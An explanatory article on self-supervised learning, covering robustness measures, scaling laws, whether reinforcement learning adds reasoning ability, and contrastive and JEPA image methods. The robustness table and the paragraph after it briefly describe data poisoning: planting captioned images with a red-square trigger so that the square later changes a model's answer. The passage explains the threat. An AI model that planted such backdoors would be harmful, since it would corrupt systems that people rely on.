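# Self-supervised learning: general problem-solving without human labels, and its effect on robustness

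## What self-supervised learning is and what is claimed for it

Self-supervised learning is a form of machine learning in which a model learns from targets taken from the data itself, such as the next word of a text or a missing piece of an image, rather than from answers written by people. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means giving the model examples, measuring how far its output is from the target, and changing the weights to reduce the error. Supervised, weakly supervised and self-supervised learning differ in where the target comes from.

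Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mostly from unlabelled text, and many models for images, video and sound learn in a similar way. This method, called self-supervised learning, is attractive because nobody has to label the data. Some researchers have also claimed that it produces general problem-solving ability, and that the resulting models hold up better when conditions change and treat people more fairly.

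### One photograph, three kinds of training

In supervised learning, a person labels a photograph of a cat as "cat", chosen from a fixed list of categories. The model receives the pixels and scores every category, and training raises the score of "cat". The standard version of ImageNet, a dataset used in much of the research on image recognition, has about 1.28 million training photographs and 1,000 categories.

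Weakly supervised learning uses looser human signals that come with the data. Suppose the cat's owner posted the photograph online with the caption "Miso has found the warm spot again". The owner didn't write the caption to teach a machine, and it doesn't include the word "cat", but over millions of such pairs the words match the pictures often enough for a model to learn from them. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, used 400 million image–text pairs from the internet to train CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-text model. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for each text. For a batch of N pairs, training makes the two lists more similar in the N true pairs and less similar in the N² − N false ones. CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs give over a billion false pairings at each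 step.

Self-supervised learning needs neither labels nor captions. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut each photograph into 196 square patches, hid three quarters of them at random and trained a model to fill in the missing pixels. Because the original photograph contains the correct pixels, a computer can score each attempt by averaging the squared difference between the predicted and real pixel values in the hidden patches. Researchers call this a pretext task because they don't want the filled-in patches for their own sake. They hope that a model that can fill in a cat's ear from a paw and part of the tail has learned something about cats. He, Chen and colleagues present the link between such predictions and useful learning as a hypothesis.

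The same method can be used on text. In Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra give the example of a sentence about one animal chasing another across the savanna, with both animals' names left blank. To fill in the blanks well, a model has to learn that lions chase antelope on the savanna, while cats chase mice in kitchens.

Researchers have named these methods inconsistently. Radford and colleagues cite four earlier papers on learning from images paired with text, which described their approaches as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised. Captions are best counted as weak supervision, since people wrote them about the images. The distinction matters because Radford and colleagues found CLIP much more robust than supervised ImageNet models of the same accuracy, and this result is about learning from captions, not about learning without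 human signals. Even in the hidden-patch case, people took and selected the photographs, and Lao (2026) argues in *Position* that this too is human supervision.

### From pretraining to a usable model

The encoder is the part of a model that turns an input into a list of numbers, called the input's representation. In the hidden-patch system, the encoder receives only the visible patches, and a smaller network, the decoder, rebuilds the picture from the encoder's output. After this first, large stage of training, called pretraining, the researchers discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

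A representation does not classify images by itself, so researchers commonly test it in one of two ways. A linear probe freezes the encoder's weights and trains a simple classifier that can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in the representation. Fine-tuning continues training the encoder's own weights on the task. He and colleagues report that the same pretrained model reached 73.5% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe and 84.9% with fine-tuning, while a network of the same design trained with labels from the start reached 82.5%. The self-supervised model was therefore nine points worse than the supervised one on the first test and about two points better on the second. Both tests use labels, so "without labels" describes the pretraining but usually not the whole process of building a classifier.

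For language models, the product of pretraining is called a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then trains it to answer questions and follow instructions. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented language models, describes a base model produced by pretraining, a "midtraining" stage and an extension to longer texts. Post-training then consists of fine-tuning on example answers, tuning on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and receives rewards. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's pretraining at 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the two middle stages at 150 billion and post-training at 45 billion, which is under 1% of the total.

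A small share of the data can still make a large difference to behaviour. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes three versions that the developers made from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base. A finished chatbot is therefore a poor test of what self-supervised learning does. The base model is a better test, and comparing the two is best.

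### Why labels became a bottleneck

The most obvious reason to train without labels is the cost of labelling. A person has to look at every example, and in medicine that person is a doctor. LeCun and Misra go further and call it "impossible to label everything in the world". Unlabelled data is much easier to get. Their group at Meta pretrained a model on a billion random Instagram images, about 800 times the number of labelled photographs in standard ImageNet.

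Labels also tie a model to the task they were written for. A classifier trained on 1,000 categories has no output for a new one, and adding it means collecting more labelled pictures. A picture labelled "cat" may also show a radiator, the time of day and that the cat is asleep, but the label records none of this, so training on it does little to make the model represent these details. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) adds that in some fields nobody can know the eventual task in advance, which makes it hard to choose labels.

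Sometimes labels are unavailable. Translation systems learn from pairs of matching sentences, and many smaller languages don't have enough of them. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) lists histopathology (the study of tissue under the microscope), satellite imaging, astronomy and particle physics among the fields with plenty of observations but often no descriptions of them. Without those descriptions, models trained on captions don't help either.

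Removing the label was therefore expected to provide more data and a broader target. A label picks one entry from a list of 1,000, while the hidden patches of a single photograph, at the resolution He and colleagues used, contain about 113,000 colour values to predict. Most of that information is redundant because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. He and colleagues hide so much of the picture for this reason, since a model could fill in a few missing patches by copying nearby ones. The information that isn't redundant still covers things the label leaves out, such as the radiator in a photograph labelled "cat".

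### Three claims

LeCun and Misra made the best-known statement of the claim about general ability. They argue that babies learn how the world works largely by watching it, and that people can learn to drive in about 20 hours because they already have so much background knowledge. Training a machine to predict what it has not yet seen might give it similar knowledge, "a form of common sense". This is an argument by analogy, and they call their view of common sense a working hypothesis. Their evidence for vision was more modest. The Instagram model reached 84.2% on ImageNet after fine-tuning with labels.

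Siméoni and colleagues have since made the claim more testable. They trained an encoder with 7 billion parameters, froze it, and reported better results than specialised systems on object detection and image segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which object or region). This is a kind of generality, though a frozen encoder still needs a trained component on top of it for each task. "General problem-solving" fits language models better, because a system that continues text can attempt any problem that someone can write down.

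Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, claimed that adding a self-supervised task to ordinary labelled training can improve robustness. Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, made a similar claim for pretraining without labels, using a model with 10 billion parameters and a billion Instagram images. Balestriero and colleagues later cited both studies as evidence that self-supervised models can be fairer and more robust to adversarial examples, wrong labels and disturbed inputs, but their survey also lists robustness and fairness among the open questions. In 2025, Siméoni and colleagues mentioned robustness to changed inputs in their introduction as a known property of such models.

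Goyal and colleagues are also the main source for the claim that self-supervised models are more beneficial. They describe theirs as "more fair, less harmful and less biased" than supervised models or models trained on ImageNet. Their Instagram images came from 192 countries, judging by a sample of 10 million, and they did not filter the images to balance them. Comparing this model with a supervised ImageNet model changes both the labels and the pictures. If the Instagram model works better on photographs from poorer countries, it may be because its training data included such photographs.

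"Beneficial" here refers only to how a vision model treats different groups of people, not to what anyone does with it. LeCun and Misra cite a different kind of benefit, which is that self-supervised language models extended Facebook's hate-speech filters to languages with very little training data. None of the three claims implies the others. A model might be good at many tasks and fail at all of them in fog. Robust models can also be used for harm, and Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) warn in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that more reliable machine learning could also serve mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

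### What "robust" can mean

*An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) gives the example of a network that learned from clean, sunny pictures and may struggle in the rain. This is one of at least six kinds of fragility that researchers test.

| Kind of robustness | What the model faces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Image corruption | A bad sensor, bad weather or software damages the picture but leaves its subject alone. | Fog, blur or heavy compression covers the cat. |
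| Natural distribution shift | Real, unedited data comes from a different source than the training data. | The cat turns up in a painting or a piece of embroidery. |
| Adversarial examples | An attacker computes a tiny change that causes an error. | Each colour value moves by at most 4 steps out of 255, and "cat" becomes "toaster". |
| Wrong training labels | Some of the answers in the training data are mistaken. | Annotators marked one cat in five as "dog". |
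| Out-of-distribution detection | The input is unlike anything in training, and the model should flag it. | A chest X-ray reaches a classifier of pets. |
| Poisoning | An attacker plants examples in the training data. | Someone uploads cats with a red square in the corner and the caption "dog", so that the square later changes the answer. |

Wrong labels and poisoning affect a model during training, and the other four problems affect it in use. Pretraining without labels cannot be harmed by wrong labels, although fine-tuning afterwards can. Pretraining can still be poisoned, because an attacker has many opportunities to add tampered images to a billion that nobody has looked at.

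Comparing models on any of this takes some care, because a better model tends to do better everywhere. Taori and colleagues imagine one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted one, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second wins on the shifted test, yet it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. They therefore measure effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict:

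ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies of model f on the standard and shifted tests, and β gives the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. A model with no special robustness has ρ = 0.

Using this measure on 204 ImageNet models, Taori and colleagues found that one kind of robustness was a poor predictor of another. Among the models with special training or extra data, robustness to image corruption correlated only weakly (r = 0.24) with robustness on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating the original test set's procedure. Robustness to adversarial attacks had almost no correlation with robustness on ImageNetV2 (r = −0.05).

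*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) gives evidence that training on artificially distorted photographs helps with some natural shifts but not all. On a collection of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects, this training cut the error rate from 63.9% to 53.2%. But when models trained to classify North American shopfronts were tested on French ones, error rates roughly doubled, and none of the distortion methods tried made much difference.

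More recently, in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) studied when gains in robustness carry over. They used adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples, on five sets of small medical images. Accuracy under attack rose from almost zero to between 57% and 74%. Accuracy on corrupted images improved in four of the five sets, including PathMNIST, where it rose from 24.9% to 45.8%. But adversarial training reduced accuracy on ordinary images, from 88.6% to 76.1% on PathMNIST. A hospital with one well-kept scanner might reasonably prefer the less robust model because it is more accurate on ordinary images.

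Adversarial training can also make a model less robust. Image collections often contain accidental clues, such as water behind most of the waterbirds, and a model that relies on the water will fail on a duck in a field. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) show mathematically in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* that adversarial perturbations can make a simple two-feature classifier rely more on the accidental clue when that clue is easier to read than the real feature. When the real feature is easier to read, or the clue is only moderately reliable, a common type of perturbation reduces that reliance. Their experiments use artificial data, so it is still unclear how often each case occurs with real images.

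The benefit of pretraining is similarly uneven. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), starting from a pretrained network instead of from scratch raised one standard architecture's average score by 22.5 points on datasets with controlled shifts, and by 15.2 points on real-world datasets, where several shifts can occur together and are not separated.

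## How predicting text produces general abilities

Nearly all language models begin with the same pretext task, which is to predict the next token of a text.

### The next-token loss

A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 entries or more. The model receives the tokens up to some point and outputs a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The training program looks up the probability of the token that really came next and takes its negative logarithm as the cost. The loss is the average cost over a text of T tokens:

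L = −(1/T) Σ log₂ P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is 6.64 bits if the model gave the true token a probability of 0.01, and 0.15 bits if it gave a probability of 0.9. The average loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each token follows the preceding text, a property called calibration. Every position has its own target, so a 1,000-token article provides about a thousand training examples.

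A model can reduce the loss a good deal by learning which words are common and which tend to follow each other. Reducing it further takes more than these word statistics. Suppose the training text contains "347 + 585 = 932". A model that has learned only that a three-digit number comes next spreads its probability evenly over 900 numbers, so its loss on the answer is 9.8 bits, while a model that can add has a loss near zero. A model could also memorise sums, but there are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, and learning to carry digits takes far less of its capacity.

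Predicting text can also teach a model to translate. When "The key is under the doormat" comes before "La clé est sous le", a model that knows only French can tell that a noun follows, and might divide its probability between *lit* (bed), *tapis* (rug) and *pont* (bridge). To put that probability on *paillasson* (doormat) instead, a model has to use the English sentence. Similarly, a model might have to complete the argument "Anna is older than Ben, and Ben is older than Carl. The youngest of the three is". If it gives the three names equal probability, its loss on the name is 1.58 bits. To avoid that loss, it has to represent the order of their ages.

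The loss also measures compression. Arithmetic coding uses a model's probabilities to compress text, spending fewer bits on tokens the model rated more likely. The compressed file's length is within about two bits of the total loss over all the tokens, measured in bits. At 3 bits per token, a 1,000-token article shrinks to 375 bytes, roughly a tenth of its plain-text size, though the recipient needs a copy of the model to unpack it. People who expect prediction to lead to understanding often argue that a good enough compressor must have found the rules of addition, because the shortest description of a page of sums uses them. This argument is sound for sums, but a compressor also gains from spelling habits, page layouts and memorised passages, and the loss does not separate these gains from those that come from reasoning.

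### From fine-tuning to examples in the prompt

Successive models in OpenAI's GPT series showed how much a next-token model could do without being retrained for each task. GPT-1, from June 2018, had 117 million parameters. After pretraining it, its developers still needed labels to fine-tune it separately for each task, with few changes to its design. It scored 72.8 on GLUE, a collection of language tests, against a previous best of 68.9, and it beat systems designed for single tasks.

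OpenAI skipped fine-tuning for GPT-2 (2019), which had 1.5 billion parameters, and instead wrote the task into the text, for example by adding "TL;DR:" after an article to get a summary. The model set records on seven of eight text-prediction tests, but its summaries and translations were poor. GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters, and its prompts could include a few solved examples. With such examples and no change to its weights, it got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit ones and about a quarter of four-digit ones.

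Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Next-token training encourages this because many documents repeat a pattern. The first few lines of an English-French glossary, for example, show that each line pairs a word with its translation, and a model that picks this up predicts the remaining lines better. Putting examples in the prompt is still the standard way to test a base model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues put eight solved problems before each question because their base models could not reliably follow instructions.

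In-context learning is harder when a task combines several skills. If each of four steps could use any of 20 skills, there are 160,000 possible tasks, too many to learn one at a time. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that success depends on recognising that the examples combine skills, and then on matching each skill to its step. Training can make models better at combining skills. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), fine-tuning on short texts that combined up to three skills made models better at combining four or five skills that those texts had not used. *Composition-RL* (2026) got a similar result with reinforcement learning on maths problems. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on single problems solved 40.3% of three-part chains, compared with 69.4% for one trained on two-part chains.

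### Scaling laws

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls along smooth curves as models, data and computing power grow. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the result in 2022, in work known by the name of their model, Chinchilla. Their formula gives the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, since text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited data. The published fit was E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with loss measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 3.7 bits per token. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, which takes about 100 times the computation, lowers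 the predicted loss to 3.1 bits. The minimum, E, is 2.4 bits.

This form of equation is still in use. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, fitted it to models trained on chess games and then extended it to predict the results of reinforcement learning:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R is the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, L the pretraining loss, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the computing power used for reinforcement learning and C₀ a fixed reference amount. The first term is a model's performance after the reference amount, and g is how much it improves with each tenfold increase. Lower pretraining loss predicted better results almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.99 at the highest reference amount), and models pretrained on more tokens improved faster. A billion-parameter language model trained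 on maths text followed the same pattern.

Chinchilla's recipe of about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. But smaller models take less compute to run, so developers often train them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, for example, was trained on more than 800.

### Does better prediction bring problem-solving with it?

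A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but researchers still have to test whether its abilities improve as the loss falls. The cleanest tests use small artificial worlds, where researchers control everything the model reads. Shen and colleagues pretrained models only to predict the moves in human chess games, then tested them on 1,480 puzzles. For a given amount of computing power, the model size that best predicted human moves was also close to the best size for solving puzzles, even though the models had not yet been trained on puzzles. The models solved almost none of the hardest puzzles.

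In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained a small model on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that took two to ten arithmetic operations. With 128 attempts per problem, the model solved nearly all problems in that range but almost none that took 15 to 20 operations. It had learned the individual operations, but could not combine many more of them than its training problems required.

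This is partly because the loss averages over all tokens, and most tokens in most texts need no reasoning. In the example about Anna, Ben and Carl, the inference lowers the loss by 1.58 bits at a single position. Published text also tends to give the result and leave out the false starts. And a model that predicts games between ordinary players does best by imitating them, including their mistakes.

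Better text prediction brings abilities that nobody trained for, but those abilities depend on what the text contains, so good prediction only partly implies general problem-solving. Yann LeCun's wider objection, that text is the wrong material for learning how the world works, is best discussed alongside the models he proposes for images and video.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

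The systems that solve hard problems have also been trained with reinforcement learning. For maths and code, the model usually writes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If this only brings out abilities the base model already had, most of the systems' problem-solving ability comes from pretraining.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a base model's pass@1 on a problem is 2%, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%. A model that had learned something new should solve problems that the base model misses even after hundreds of attempts.

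"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compared Qwen and Llama base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on maths, code and visual problems. It measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained versions solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models solved more when k was large. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In one of the paper's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, raised pass@k across the whole range of k.

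With enough attempts, a model can reach the right number by chance. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposed a stricter measure that counts an answer only if both it and the reasoning are correct, and concluded that reinforcement learning does promote correct reasoning. Lucky guesses are less likely to explain success in code, where a program has to pass a set of tests, and the base models also caught up there with models trained by reinforcement learning.

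*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) more directly tests whether reinforcement learning can teach a model new abilities. The team invented a small programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so the language could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model failed all 128 attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning produced no improvement. The team then rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed, and later switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The starting model had already been through post-training, so this isn't a pure test of a base model, but the result is hard to explain as only a reshuffling of what the model could already do.

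The failure of ordinary reinforcement learning on such problems has a simple mathematical cause, which Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, spell out. A common algorithm scores each attempt by comparing its reward r with the average r̄ of its group:

A = (r − r̄) / (σ + ε)

σ is the spread of rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, r and r̄ are both 0, so every attempt's score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. To avoid this, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned on a few solutions from a teacher model, for about 20 problems, before each round of reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Part of that gain comes from distillation, because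 the teacher supplied solutions that the model had not found.

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the dispute has no general answer, because the outcome depends on whether the base model can carry out the separate steps and whether it ever produces a complete solution. If it can do both, reinforcement learning makes success more frequent. If it can carry out the steps but never combines them, there may be no success to reward. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the second case with chains of four text operations. Without a warm-up, reinforcement learning stayed below 3% accuracy. After a supervised warm-up on such chains, accuracy was about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

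The word-problem experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue fits this account. On problems with up to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, raised pass@128 too, by up to 42 points. Training on much harder problems did not work. Reinforcement learning also failed to carry the skill over to a second kind of story when such stories made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, but 1% was enough.

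Bansal and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the fine-tuning that usually comes before reinforcement learning. In their billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32, while reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model raised both. This can't be the whole explanation, because the maths models of Yue and colleagues skipped fine-tuning and still fell behind when given many attempts. Bansal and colleagues started from much weaker models, which had more room to improve, and tested no more than 32 attempts.

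Later experiments examined how reinforcement learning changes a model's answers. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on competition maths rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with reinforcement learning. They let the base model write the answers and substituted the trained model's token only where the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. However, a few tokens can change everything that follows them, and the answers became nearly twice as long. On easy chess puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly strengthened good moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it promoted some correct moves that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also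 reinforced wrong ones.

There is much less evidence that reinforcement learning produces new strategies. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a model to solve puzzles in a scrambled number system by working either forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Models that knew only one method levelled off at 50–60% on longer problems. A model that knew both exceeded 95% because reinforcement learning taught it which to use for each problem, but it developed no third method. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning raised accuracy on one geometry skill by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new approach.

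Short reinforcement learning runs may miss some gains. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that standard runs stall after a few hundred steps because a penalty for moving away from the starting model comes to dominate. Periodically resetting that starting point lets training continue. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. The same study looked at 29 problems that another model solved only after reinforcement learning, and its base model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts.

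On balance, reinforcement learning mostly makes rare successes reliable. It can also teach a model to combine skills in new ways, when the model already has those skills and can earn some reward. All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, so they are weaker evidence of what the largest training runs can do.

### Reasoning during pretraining, and the supply of text

If so much depends on the base model, it makes sense to work on reasoning earlier. Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to base models that had not finished pretraining. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on school maths from about 2% to 18%, although some runs that early did not improve at all. On harder problems, adding 10 billion tokens of maths and reasoning text to the pretraining data increased the gain from reinforcement learning much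 more than making the model four times larger did. Zhang, Neubig and Yue inserted a stage of next-token training on problems at the edge of the model's ability, which beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems for the same computing power.

Others change the pretraining task. Hatamizadeh and colleagues have a model write a short thought before it predicts the next token, and reward the thought according to how much it raises the probability of the true token. The method needs no labels or answer checker, so it can use ordinary text.

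Getting more out of each text matters because the supply is finite. In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and that models would have used all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. According to the Chinchilla fit, training on all 300 trillion tokens instead of Olmo 3's roughly 6 trillion would lower the loss by only about 0.1 bits per token. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data behind the formula, and a small drop in loss can matter if it falls on the tokens that need reasoning. Still, the small predicted gain helps explain why developers have turned to reinforcement learning and to problems that models make for themselves. Shen and colleagues also found that the best share of computing power for reinforcement learning grows with the total budget.

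### What the combined systems can do in late 2026

GPT-3 failed most four-digit additions, while GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest current models, scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment," so pretraining shares the credit for this improvement with post-training.

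Ability also varies between fields. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, a record, but its 164 on the software engineering index is below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The software around a model may also affect its scores. OpenAI reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, while ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the organisation's standard set-up, which lets the model carry notes forward.

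AI systems have also settled open problems in mathematics, including the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. Such successes don't show how often the systems fail, so Adamczewski and Bloom (*FrontierMath Erdős*) tested five of them on the same 68 open problems, with $300 of computing per problem. The systems had no human help, and a computer checked every proof. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and the other four systems solved none.

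## How models learn from images and video without labels

A language model can give a probability to every token that might come next because its vocabulary is small enough to list. This is impractical for images, since a patch of 16 by 16 pixels holds 768 colour values with 256 possible settings each, which makes more than 10^1,849 different patches. Researchers have therefore developed other pretext tasks for images. Contrastive learning and self-distillation compare altered copies of one image. Masked reconstruction fills in hidden pixels with a single best guess. Joint-embedding prediction fills in a representation of the hidden part instead of its pixels.

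Methods that train an encoder by comparing representations can fail because the encoder produces both sides of the comparison. It could reduce the error to zero by giving every image the same representation, which would make the encoder useless. Researchers call this failure collapse, and every such method needs some way to prevent it.

### Contrastive learning

SimCLR, which Google researchers released in 2020, begins by making two altered copies of every photograph in a batch, with random cropping, colour changes and blurring. An encoder turns each copy into a representation. A small extra network, which the researchers discard after training, turns that into a shorter list of numbers, z. For copy i, whose partner is copy j, the loss is

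ℓ = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

This loss is called InfoNCE. The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner, and its sum runs over every copy in the batch except i. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature, τ, sets how sharply the loss separates close matches from distant ones.

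Suppose one copy of a cat photograph has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner, 0.2 to a dog and 0 to a lorry. With τ = 0.5, the three exponentials are 4.95, 1.49 and 1, so the partner's probability is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If the encoder collapses, all three similarities are 1, the probability is one third, the same as guessing, and the loss is 1.10. With 4,096 photographs in a batch, each copy has 8,190 wrong candidates, and the loss of a collapsed encoder rises to 9.0.

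The wrong candidates prevent collapse, but processing thousands of them at once takes a lot of memory. MoCo, a 2019 method from Facebook researchers, keeps a queue of 65,536 representations from recent batches and reuses them as wrong candidates. Entries from a rapidly changing encoder would soon be out of date, so MoCo computes them with a second encoder that changes slowly. After each step, the second encoder's weights become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the main encoder's.

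The choice of alterations determines what the encoder learns to ignore. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so unless the alterations change the colours, the encoder can take the shortcut of matching the crops by colour alone. With colour changes, it relies less on colour, which could hurt if the eventual task is to tell ripe fruit from unripe. The loss also treats a photograph of a different cat as just as wrong a match for a cat photograph as a picture of a lorry. CLIP uses nearly the same loss, but pairs each image with a caption instead of a second altered copy.

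### Self-distillation

In 2020, DeepMind researchers showed with BYOL that a model can learn without the wrong candidates. BYOL gives one altered copy of an image to a "student" network and another to a "teacher", whose weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. A small network called the predictor predicts the teacher's representation from the student's. The loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the teacher's representation after both are scaled to the same length. Training uses this loss to update the student and the predictor but not the teacher directly, a technique called stop-gradient.

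Collapse would still give BYOL a perfect score, but BYOL doesn't collapse. It reached 74.3% on ImageNet with a linear probe, against 69.3% for SimCLR with the same network design. There is still no complete explanation for why it avoids collapse. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that training with a moving average and stop-gradient does not, in general, minimise any well-defined objective, so a falling loss does not provide the guarantee it would in an ordinary training run.

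DINO, from Facebook and the French institute Inria in 2021, uses the same student and teacher but compares probabilities. Each network spreads its probability over 65,536 categories that nobody has defined, and training moves the student's distribution towards the teacher's. The teacher receives only large crops, while the student also receives small ones, so the student may have to match from a paw the distribution that the teacher produced from most of the cat. The networks could collapse by putting all their probability on one category or by spreading it evenly over all of them. DINO prevents the first by subtracting a running average of the teacher's scores from its current scores, and the second by using a low temperature to make the teacher's distribution more peaked.

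### Filling in pixels or filling in representations

Masked reconstruction avoids collapse because its targets are the photograph's own pixels, which the encoder cannot change. If the encoder gave the same output for every photograph, the decoder could only predict an average picture, and the error would be large. But the loss counts every pixel, including unimportant ones. *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) gives the example of two patches that show the same object but differ in hundreds of pixels because of lighting or image compression. The model has to use capacity to represent such differences. When a masked area could plausibly be filled in several ways, squared error also favours the average of them, which is blurry.

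A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the representation of the missing part instead. LeCun proposed the idea in 2022. In Litman's example, the model sees the bonnet of a car and has to predict the representation of the wheels, which it can do only if its encoding of the bonnet captures that this is a car. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, apply the method to video. Their loss is

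‖P(E(x), m) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

Here x is a video with patches removed, y is the full video and m marks where the missing patches were. E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Ē is a slow-moving average of the encoder. sg is the stop-gradient, and the double bars denote the sum of absolute differences over the hidden patches only. A representation can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

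There is some direct evidence that JEPAs benefit from not having to reconstruct pixels. When Maes and colleagues added a pixel-reconstruction loss to a JEPA that controls a simulated block-pushing task, its success rate fell from 96% to 86%. But earlier work found that JEPAs can favour easily predicted features, such as a background that never moves, over the objects that matter.

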